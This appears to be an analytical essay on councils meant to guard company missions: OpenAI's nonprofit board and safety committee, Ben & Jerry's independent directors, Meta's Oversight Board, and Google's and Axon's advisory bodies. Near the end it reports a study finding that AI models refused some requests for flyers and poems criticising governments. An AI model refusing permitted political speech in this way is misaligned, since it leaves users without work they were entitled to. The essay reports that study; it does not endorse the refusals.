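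OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company collapse. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's duties, but it gave employees no reason to stay.

The directors also failed to make their case. Their public statement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples, so staff who knew Altman had to decide whether to support him without being able to check the accusation. Journalists later reported that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, that some of them thought Altman was selling products too hastily, and that he had clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

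At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, former directors testified that Altman had misled them. They have an interest in defending their decision, but their testimony supports the reason they gave at the time, which was about honesty and did not mention safety. The testimony came two and a half years too late to persuade the staff. A council that may dismiss a founder should collect its evidence beforehand and be ready to publish it on the day of the dismissal. It should also confirm that the founder's replacement supports the decision, since Murati signed the letter against the board three days after the board promoted her.

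Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Sutskever and Murati, whom colleagues and reporters considered among the more safety-minded leaders, both left to start competing companies.

### The nonprofit keeps control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The subsidiary would have become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would have kept a large stake but not a deciding vote. The plan would also have removed a cap on investors' profits, as SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had demanded in return for new funding.

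OpenAI needed approval to restructure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has much of its business. After talks with them, the company announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general did not object to the revised plan, which took effect on 28 October 2025. They had succeeded in defending the nonprofit's power where its own directors had failed two years earlier. OpenAI's employees could not force the attorneys general out by threatening to resign.

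The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the company after the restructuring, but it has much more power than an ordinary shareholder with that stake.

| Power | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the company's directors | The foundation | Most of its directors also sit on the company's board |
| Veto a change of purpose and certain major deals | The foundation | Does not cover everyday decisions |
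| Require safeguards or halt a release | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The rule against sitting on both boards covers only its chair |
| Remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year | Holders of two-thirds of the other shares | The foundation chooses the replacements |
| Enforce the conditions of the restructuring | The two attorneys general | They may lack the staff or the will |

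The safety committee's power is unusually strong. It can stop a release even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds, so executives cannot avoid a veto by declining to say that a model has crossed a threshold. The attorneys general also defined safety and security issues to include everything the committee does and decides, which makes it hard for the company to argue that a decision is outside the committee's authority.

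On safety and security, the company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and not shareholders' profits. The directors cannot be liable for following this rule. Fried and Reiter point out that many AI projects raise safety questions, so the rule could apply to much of the business.

The weakest part of the arrangement is its membership. When the foundation began, seven of its eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The eighth chaired the safety committee, and the attorneys general require that chair to stay off the company's board. If the company's board approves a risky release and the foundation then considers a veto, most of the people reviewing the decision will be the ones who made it. OpenAI says that sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance". The attorneys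 general also require most of the company's directors to be independent of its management, but a director with no ties to Altman may still be reluctant to veto something they recently voted for.

Gioino writes that Altman selected the current board. But D'Angelo, who helped dismiss Altman, is still on it, and the foundation has since added Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee.

Ordinary shareholders have little power to change the board. After the restructuring, Microsoft held 27% of the company, and employees and other investors held 47%. Assuming one vote per share, removing a director without the foundation takes two-thirds of that combined 74%, or just over 49% of all shares, so employees and other investors could not do it without Microsoft. Even if shareholders removed a director, the foundation could fill the seat with anyone it liked.

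### Who can hold the foundation to its mission?

Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit, claiming that the two men had broken a founding agreement with him. He dropped the case that June and filed a similar one in August. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against him. The verdict left the new structure in place. It did not settle whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman in 2023, because the case was about promises Musk said the founders had made to him.

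That leaves the attorneys general as the main outside enforcers. They can apparently intervene if the foundation appoints or keeps directors who neglect the mission, or lets its safety committee fail in its duties. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, means or political influence to do this well, and do not see who else could.

The conditions could also change. In June 2026 OpenAI was expected to list its shares, and Fried told Gioino that if investors disliked the structure, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify it. He was less worried about OpenAI dropping the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the attorneys general still require the foundation to attend to safety.

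### A board in charge of the mission but not the staff

At Ben & Jerry's, the council was an independent board that served as a check on a corporate owner, and the founders sided with the board. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started the company in Vermont in 1978 and kept control after it sold shares to the public in 1984. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. Unilever, a large consumer-goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to the independent board to protect the founders' social aims.

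The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected their own successors and the chair. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors requested the removal.

These directors had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of the brand. They could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in any way that a majority of the board reasonably found inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever was responsible for finance, operations and everything else the agreement did not give to the board. After consulting one or two directors, it also appointed the chief executive, who controlled the staff.

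For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to a complaint the directors later filed in court, they objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. If this account is accurate, the board changed a major business decision without a public fight. Even so, the directors sometimes considered suing.

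### The dispute over sales in Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in the territories it controls beyond its 1967 borders. Activists began pressing the board to leave those territories in about 2014. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there, and that October an amendment removed the territories from Zinger's licence. He kept selling there. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so he could hardly sell in Israel but not in the settlements.

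On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The directors had wanted to say nothing about staying in Israel, but the chief executive added a sentence promising that the brand would stay "through a different arrangement". The directors were responsible for the social mission, but the people who ran the website reported to the chief executive. The directors gave their own statement to NBC News, accusing Unilever of breaking the acquisition agreement.

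The backlash fell mainly on Unilever. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund held $111 million of its shares. Senators demanded that Unilever reverse the decision. Nelson Peltz, an investor who buys into struggling companies and presses for changes, told Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott, and joined the company's board in 2022.

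Zinger sued both companies, and Unilever used the lawsuit to bypass the directors. In June 2022, six months before the licence was due to expire, Unilever settled by giving him everything he needed to run the business, including the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name but not the English trademarks. He now owned his business outright, so the directors had no licence left to cancel and he could sell in the settlements indefinitely.

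The directors sued in July, after the transfer had closed, and settled in December without getting what they had sought. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, unless Unilever reasonably objected. It also agreed to support Palestinian almond farmers, and an amended agreement set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years.

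### The owner replaces the directors

The settlement led to further disputes. Mittal chose two groups that supported boycotting Israel, and Unilever refused to pay them. An arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that the refusal was reasonable. That November the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked more donations, failed to pay the almond farmers and stopped four attempts to post about Israel on social media. They later added claims that it had suppressed criticism of Donald Trump and forced out a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

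Unilever also controlled the money. Ben & Jerry's had been giving about $5 million a year to a charitable foundation, two of whose trustees also sat on the independent board. In 2025 Unilever stopped the payments, saying the trustees had resisted basic oversight. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (Alfred, 2026) reports that Unilever's audit found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls. In July 2026 the foundation's three employees had to leave their offices, and it announced it would suspend operations on 31 December unless it won in court, according to *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026). The owner replied that it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation, according to *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey,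 2026).

By then the owner was Magnum, a new company formed in December 2025 when Unilever separated off its ice cream brands. Around the same time, Magnum limited independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the owner's two appointees. The original agreement prevented the owner from simply removing directors, but Magnum got much the same result by changing who could serve. A charter that protects council members from removal should therefore also protect them from new eligibility rules.

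On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he found the merger agreement gave neither the directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments in their own names. The agreement promised Ben & Jerry's a court order if Unilever broke its terms, but this was of limited use to the directors if they could not sue for the company, which the owner ran.

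Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) describes their experience in fields such as civil rights, free speech and economic equity. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Cohen argued the company had added them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The new directors may prove independent, but Magnum had reportedly planned to appoint a new chair who would then choose the other independent directors, so the owner could end up determining all of the board's later members, either directly or through the chair.

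In September Magnum alleged that Mittal had mistreated colleagues, put friends on the board and directed about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called this a campaign to intimidate her for defending Palestinian rights, and she is suing for defamation. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) sets out both sides. The allegations are unproven, but a council whose members answer only to one another needs an outside process for dealing with misconduct. The owner should not control that process, because an owner could use an accusation to get rid of a critic.

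The lawsuits were still going on in December 2026. Greenfield had resigned in protest in September 2025, and Cohen was campaigning against Magnum. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) reports that the brand's sales had grown 9% so far that year and that it still ran social campaigns, including support for refugees in Britain. Despite these campaigns, it is hard to tell whether the brand would again take a stand that cost its owner money.

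### Can mission guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter see the same flaw in both companies. Investors can judge ordinary directors by the company's profits and replace them. A mission such as benefiting humanity has no comparable measure, so a company cannot reward mission guardians for pursuing it well. If the guardians also choose their own successors, nobody can replace them when they fail, and they become what Fried and Reiter call "agents without principals". Such guardians may harm investors and also set back their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

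By their count, only three companies have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit:

| Company | Guardians | Can investors remove them? | Time before an open conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Independent directors | No | About 21 years |
| OpenAI | Directors of the nonprofit | No | About 4 years |
| Anthropic | Trustees | Yes, by a large majority | None in the first 3 years |

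They exclude companies where the mission depends on profit. The chocolate maker Hershey, for example, belongs largely to a trust that uses its dividends to support a school, so the trustees and the other shareholders want much the same thing. They also exclude the clothing company Patagonia, which has a trust to guard its mission but no outside investors to object. These exclusions are sensible but leave very few cases.

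Both companies with guardians whom investors could not remove had a crisis, but two cases are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. If half of all such arrangements ended in a crisis, two chosen at random would both do so a quarter of the time, and if a third did, one time in nine. The two were also not chosen at random, since OpenAI inherited its structure from its start as a nonprofit and Ben & Jerry's negotiated its own. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians might work well elsewhere for a long time, or indefinitely.

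It is also hard to say how much harm the guardians did. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of its market value soon after the 2021 announcement, but it published disappointing financial results at about the same time. Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, later retired, but the Reuters headline they cite connects his retirement with Peltz's arrival and the "GSK debacle", the company's failed attempt to buy a healthcare business. At OpenAI, the directors put investors' money at serious risk, but Altman's return saved it. The paper discloses that Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

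The harm to the mission is clearest at Ben & Jerry's, where the directors' attempt to stop sales ended up making them permanent. Fried and Reiter write that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe" because Altman stayed while most of the directors and several safety-minded researchers left. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and some of the researchers might have left anyway.

Fried and Reiter also argue that the directors at Ben & Jerry's strayed from their mission. The company's articles describe that mission as "nonpartisan", and its listed priorities included sustainability and charity. But the articles also include the aim of eliminating "injustices in our local, national and international communities", which the directors could reasonably have read as covering the West Bank. The mission was broad enough that both sides could claim to be following the text.

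In both cases the mission suffered because the guardians lost. If OpenAI's employees had stayed, Altman would have gone. If Unilever had not transferred the Israeli business, Zinger's licence would have expired. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors of Ben & Jerry's may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. Letting investors remove guardians, as Anthropic does, might have discouraged both boards from starting fights they could not win, but it would also have discouraged winnable fights in which investors stood to lose money.

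Fried and Reiter doubt that ordinary directors, chosen by investors, would have caused either crisis, and they are probably right. But ordinary directors would also have been less likely to stop a profitable activity that harmed people outside the company, which is the reason for having guardians.

### Or do they do too little?

Critics usually make the opposite complaint, that guardians give way to people who want profit. Fried and Reiter cite *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*. The note describes employees paid in shares as "superstakeholders" who care more about profit than about a company's social mission, and concludes that a drift towards profit may be inevitable. Other scholars add that investors who supply money in stages can hold back the next payment until a company gives safety less priority.

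Much of OpenAI's history fits this account. In 2015 its stated goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It dropped those words when it took Microsoft's money in 2019, and it removed the cap on investors' profits in 2025. It would have ended the nonprofit's control too if the attorneys general had allowed it. Each change had a practical reason, since OpenAI could not have trained its most expensive models on donations alone. But a company drifting from its mission would also see a good reason for each step.

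The reasons for the employees' revolt are less clear. They had money at stake, as the theory of amoral drift predicts, but they may also have trusted Altman, feared for their jobs or resented a board that would not explain itself. Their letter does not show which of these mattered most.

The board's conduct in 2023 fits both criticisms, because it took a drastic step and then backed down. Fried and Reiter themselves expect OpenAI's present directors to do too little for now. Rivals have caught up, so holding back one company would protect the public less, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The foundation also profits from the company's success, and its directors decide which causes receive the money. They think new directors and new political disputes will make another crisis more likely over the decades. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because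 an inactive board would fit it as well as a reckless one.

If guardians mainly do too much, investors need a way to remove them. If they mainly do too little, giving investors that power would make the problem worse, and the guardians need more protection, better information and allies among the staff. Narrower powers could help with both problems. In 2023 OpenAI's directors acted on their concerns by dismissing Altman, the chief executive, which put the whole company at risk. The safety committee can now halt a single release instead. That would harm employees and investors much less than losing Altman, so they would have less reason to revolt, and the committee would have less reason to fear acting.

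Even if a council strikes the right balance and stops its company from pursuing a dangerous but profitable project, competitors without a council may take it up. Fried and Reiter therefore expect guardians at one or two companies to do society little good unless the rest of the industry adopts them too. After these two crises, they doubt that many companies will choose to do so.

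## What have company-created councils achieved?

Most councils that technology companies create for themselves have much less power than OpenAI's nonprofit board, which could dismiss the chief executive, or the independent directors at Ben & Jerry's, who had a contract that put them in charge of its social mission. Among these councils, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has the fullest public record. It is also a test of whether a council can check a founder, because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's co-founder and chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes.

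### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Facebook, now Meta, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, when critics were attacking the company both for letting hate speech and disinformation spread and for removing legitimate posts under vague rules. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, its report on its first five years. Its 21 members judge Meta's decisions against the company's own rules and international human rights law. Meta chose many of the first members, but the Board now recruits its own, as a founding member explains in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*.

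| What the Board can issue | Who starts the process | Must Meta comply? |
|---|---|---|
| A ruling on a single post | A user who appeals, or Meta | Yes |
| A recommendation about rules or enforcement | The Board, usually as part of a case | No, but Meta must reply publicly within 60 days |
| A policy advisory opinion on a broader question | Meta | No, but Meta must reply publicly within 60 days |

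In 2026 the Board also began to review Meta's decisions to disable whole accounts. It issued its first such ruling in June, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

The rulings on posts are binding because Meta promised in the Board's charter to obey them, though no law requires it to. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, points out that the rulings "technically bind no one". Even so, the Board reports that Meta has kept its promise.

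Meta's promise to obey its Oversight Board's orders does not cover the Board's recommendations. In 2023 Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him.

Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money already in the trust if it dislikes a ruling. It committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, according to Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). In 2024 it promised at least $35 million a year for three more years.

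### What "75% adopted" means

The Board has issued more than 200 rulings and more than 300 recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos write that, by the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The five-year report makes the stronger claim that Meta "has implemented" 75% of them, but a company can agree to part of a recommendation without having carried it out.

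In its report for the third quarter of 2022, Meta (2022) used the same percentage, 75%, for a looser measure, the share of recommendations it had either committed to implement or was still exploring.

Nobody outside Meta and the Board seems to have published a recount. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a public list that gives the company's answer to each recommendation, allows a partial check. The version of 5 June 2026 includes 38 recommendations that Meta had answered since 25 July 2025.

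| Meta's answer | Recommendations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing in full | 6 | 16% |
| Implementing in part | 13 | 50% |
| Still assessing whether it is feasible | 13 | 84% |
| Already does this | 5 | 97% |
| No further action | 1 | 100% |

Meta's adoption rate for these 38 recommendations is therefore 50% if only full or partial agreement counts, and 84% by the standard Meta used in 2022. Meta had not marked any of them as complete. They are recent and some take a long time to carry out, so the figures do not disprove the Board's 75% for the whole period.

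Progress on older recommendations is also slow. Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Louise Turner, 2026). An appendix covering the second half of that year lists the status of 73 recommendations about policy and enforcement, of which only 13 were complete. The list probably omits those that Meta had finished earlier.

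The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* describes how a committee of Board members grades Meta's answers using public and internal data. The committee separates changes that Meta has demonstrated with published information from those that Meta has only reported or says it already makes, a distinction that a single percentage does not show.

After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to develop a framework for measuring how well it protects elections, and to publish the results. In June 2025 Meta confirmed that it had done this. The five-year report lists the framework among the Board's achievements but admits that the Board had not yet seen Meta use it. In October 2026 Meta mistakenly removed the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during an election campaign.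 The Oversight Board (2026) then complained that Meta still had no public metrics for judging whether its enforcement worked, a central part of what the Board had requested three years earlier.

### How much the changes mattered

Some of the recommendations Meta carried out affected many people. One led it to offer first-time offenders a short lesson on the rules instead of a penalty. In three months of early 2025, nearly three million people started the lesson and more than 80% finished it, so over two million avoided a penalty. Another led Meta to let users explain the context of a post when appealing its removal. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals about posts removed as hate speech, and 80% of the users who appealed added an explanation.

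Other recommendations changed what people could say. Meta had been removing posts with the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to" or "down with" Iran's supreme leader. During the 2022 protests, the Board argued that the slogan was political rhetoric, and Meta agreed to allow it. Instagram posts containing it then rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. After Meta relaxed its treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", the Board's staff found that the number of widely viewed posts containing the word had risen by 19.5%.

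Some changes were small. After Meta improved its detection of posts about breast cancer, the system sent an extra 1,000 posts to human reviewers over 28 days instead of deleting them automatically.

These figures compare the periods before and after a change, so the Board's influence is hard to isolate. For example, Iranians might have posted the slogan more often anyway as the protests grew, and Meta might have made some of the changes without the Board. Much of the data also comes from Meta.

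Changes to Meta's general rules affect far more people than the Oversight Board's rulings on single posts, but Meta can decline the Board's recommendations for such changes. The rulings are binding, but the Board has published about 40 a year from the millions of requests it receives, and many took months.

### The January 2025 changes

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced the largest change to its content rules since the Board began work. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to one another's posts. It loosened its hate speech rules so that users could, for instance, call gay people mentally ill. It also stopped scanning for less serious violations and would act on many of them only if a user reported them.

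Zuckerberg reportedly made these decisions with a small group of advisers. He said the old system had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship". Meta did not consult the Board, and the announcement surprised its members, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*.

The Board could not suspend the changes, and it could not write an advisory opinion on them unless Meta asked for one. It had four open cases about hate speech, and Paolo Carozza, a law professor on the Board, told Engadget that it delayed deciding them so it could question Meta about the new rules. But nobody can appeal to the Board against the end of a fact-checking programme, because its cases come from appeals about posts.

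On 23 April 2025 the Oversight Board published rulings in 11 cases, its first to address Meta's changes to its content rules. The Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticises Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without saying whether it had studied their effect on human rights. It adds that the new rules did not affect the outcome of any case. A majority of members agreed with Meta that two videos objecting to transgender women in bathrooms and sport should stay up. The Board ordered Meta to remove other posts, including three that encouraged violence during riots in Britain in 2024.

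The Board also made 17 recommendations. It asked Meta to assess how the new rules might harm gay and transgender people, immigrants and people in poorer countries, and to report on this every six months. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing whether this was feasible, and its public list still showed that answer a year later. Meta met its duty to reply within 60 days without accepting or rejecting the request, and the new rules stayed in force. Companies that must reply to a council should also have a deadline for deciding on its recommendations.

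Meta later asked the Board what factors to consider in each country when expanding Community Notes outside the United States, taking for granted that the expansion would happen. The Board advised against introducing the system where it could increase the risk of harm until Meta had shown that it could reduce that risk. In June 2026 Meta agreed to follow this advice in part. By September, according to the German site FinanzNachrichten (2026), Meta was planning to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, and the Board was again warning of the risks.

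The Board's own views may have shifted too. *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, argues that the Board's April 2025 rulings suggest a more permissive attitude to harmful and discriminatory speech. That could be an early sign of capture, if members were adjusting to what Meta would accept. It could also reflect new members, or an honest belief that the old rules went too far, and a handful of rulings is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

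The Board has also learned about important practices late. Meta gave influential users a special review, called cross-check, which could leave their posts up for weeks or months even when they broke the rules. The Board investigated the programme thoroughly only after a whistleblower had revealed it to the public, and it then made 32 recommendations. Meta later reported that it had cut the time taken to resolve most cross-check reviews by 96%. The Board can do good work once it has the facts, but it relies on Meta to answer its questions and has no right to search the company's records.

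### Money and a possible role in AI

In April 2025 Carozza, by then a co-chair of the Board, told Reuters there was no reason to think Meta had "soured on the board". A year later, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. The Board's staff expected layoffs, and Meta had been sending it fewer cases and policy questions.

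The pressure eased in May 2026, when Meta promised extra money to keep its Oversight Board running through 2028. Carozza reports in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta also agreed to keep referring cases and answering questions. Neither side disclosed the amount (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*).

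The trust worked as intended, because Meta could not take back what it had already paid. But Meta is still the only contributor, so every few years the Board must negotiate its funding with the company it judges. Meta cut the funding as part of company-wide cost reductions to pay for AI infrastructure, and nothing suggests that it was punishing a particular ruling. A council can therefore lose its funding even when its rulings have offended no one, which is a reason to seek several funders or a fund large enough to last indefinitely.

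Meta's Oversight Board has looked to AI companies for new work. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that some have privately said they would be open to it, though none had said so publicly by April 2026. Meta would first have to approve changes to the Board's legal documents, and it had not agreed to by then. Its hesitation is understandable, because it now competes with these companies and Board members have received years of confidential briefings about its systems. But the approval requirement lets Meta decide whether the Board can ever become less dependent on it.

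In July 2026 the Oversight Board published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), a study of how AI models respond to requests for flyers and poems that criticise governments. The models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, describes the Board as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. Suzanne Nossel, another member, had already criticised Anthropic's constitution for Claude because it gives users no way to appeal and provides for no outside review. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, she concedes that the Board's own powers are "sharply limited". She returned to the subject in September in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), and on 1 October the Board published an open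 letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

The Board's members have spent years deciding when a company should restrict political speech, and a chatbot's refusals raise much the same issues. They have no comparable experience judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A council would need different members and much faster procedures for that work.

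### Google's council lasts nine days

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The council's eight outside members were to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, but they could not block anything.

More than 2,000 employees soon signed a petition against Kay Coles James, a council member who was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They objected to her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. On 4 April Google cancelled the council before it met, saying it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

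No particular project was in dispute, and Google's AI work went on as before. The employees had asked Google to remove one member, but the company found it easier to abolish the whole council. Google had chosen every member itself, so each choice looked like an endorsement of that person's views. The council might have been more stable if outside organisations had filled some of its seats, because staff could then have disputed one nomination without endangering the others. The council also had no charter that could have slowed its cancellation.

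### Axon's ethics board and the armed drones

Axon makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police, and one of its founders, Rick Smith, is its chief executive. In 2018 the company set up an AI ethics board of outside experts. The board could only advise, but Axon listened at first, and in 2019 it accepted the board's advice not to put facial recognition on its body cameras.

In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial in which police would fly drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a far more ambitious plan than the one the board had rejected. Board members learned of it shortly before the announcement and urged him not to go ahead. Nine of the twelve then resigned, and within days Axon paused the project.

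Smith described the drone as an idea that needed more work, so the pause left him free to return to it. The effect of the board's advice on facial recognition was not permanent either. Axon followed the advice for six years, which is an achievement for a body with no formal power, but only as long as the company agreed with it. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could match faces against a watch list. By then most of the people who had given the advice had left the board.

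### Resignation as a sanction

The members of Axon's board could not delay the announcement or appeal to anyone above Smith. Once he ignored their advice, they could either stay and appear to approve or leave in protest. Their resignation probably helped stop the project, but it is hard to say how much because Smith was also facing wider public criticism.

It helped that nine members left together, while the plan was still in the news. If one had resigned alone, the company could have replaced that person with someone more agreeable. It also helped that Axon had not yet built or sold the drones, so it could pause without breaking a contract.

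Members can resign only once, however, and they lose their access to the company when they do. Those who remain are likely to be the ones who objected least. Three members stayed at Axon, too few to do much if Smith revived the plan.

Members of Meta's Oversight Board faced the same choice in early 2025, when dozens of civil-society groups urged them to resign over the new content rules. Carozza argued that a mass resignation would hurt only Meta's users, especially vulnerable ones. He had a point, because the members would have given up their power to issue binding rulings, which Axon's board never had. But if members always have some useful work left to do, Meta can ignore them on the largest questions without much risk that they will leave.

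A threat to resign might be more useful than a resignation. Members could agree in advance on what would make them leave, such as a company failing to give its reasons before launching a product they had rejected. The founder would then know before deciding what would make them resign. Even a modest power to delay decisions would usually be better still. If Axon had been required to give its board 30 days' notice before announcing any new weapon, they would have argued about it before Smith publicly committed himself.

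### Decisions that advice and publicity changed

Supporters of these councils reply that critics expect too much. Carozza told Engadget that it would be unrealistic to judge the Board by whether Meta always follows its recommendations, and that the Board is only one part of a larger system of accountability. The Board also believes that publicly exposing problems has sometimes led Meta to act later, even after Meta had rejected its recommendation.

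The best-known example of the Board's influence is the suspension of Donald Trump. In January 2021 Facebook suspended him indefinitely after he praised rioters at the US Capitol. The Board agreed that he had broken Facebook's rules but found that they did not allow an indefinite penalty. The company then limited the suspension to two years and restored his accounts in early 2023. The Board also asked for a plan for handling crises, which Meta introduced in August 2022.

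The Board has also obtained information that Meta would probably not have volunteered. At the Board's request, Meta commissioned an independent study of whether Facebook treated Palestinian and Israeli posts fairly. The study found that Meta's moderation during the May 2021 conflict appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression. Meta then said it would hire more moderators who understood the relevant dialects. Meta also now tells users when it has removed a post at a government's request and, where the law allows, which government asked.

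In most of these cases Meta had little to lose by agreeing. Telling users why a post was removed takes some engineering work but does not threaten the company's income or its relations with a president. Axon similarly accepted the advice on facial recognition when it thought the technology was not ready. The advice failed when the founder had a strong reason of his own to act, as Zuckerberg did in January 2025 and Smith did after Uvalde. An AI company's advisory council might therefore improve how a chatbot explains its refusals but have little say over whether the company releases a more powerful model.

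Advice given after a decision also helps more with posts than with AI models. Meta can restore a post it removed by mistake, though the user may have lost an audience in the meantime, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, whatever a council rules. The founding member who wrote for Just Security similarly concludes that a body that only responds to individual cases after the harm has happened is too slow for AI.
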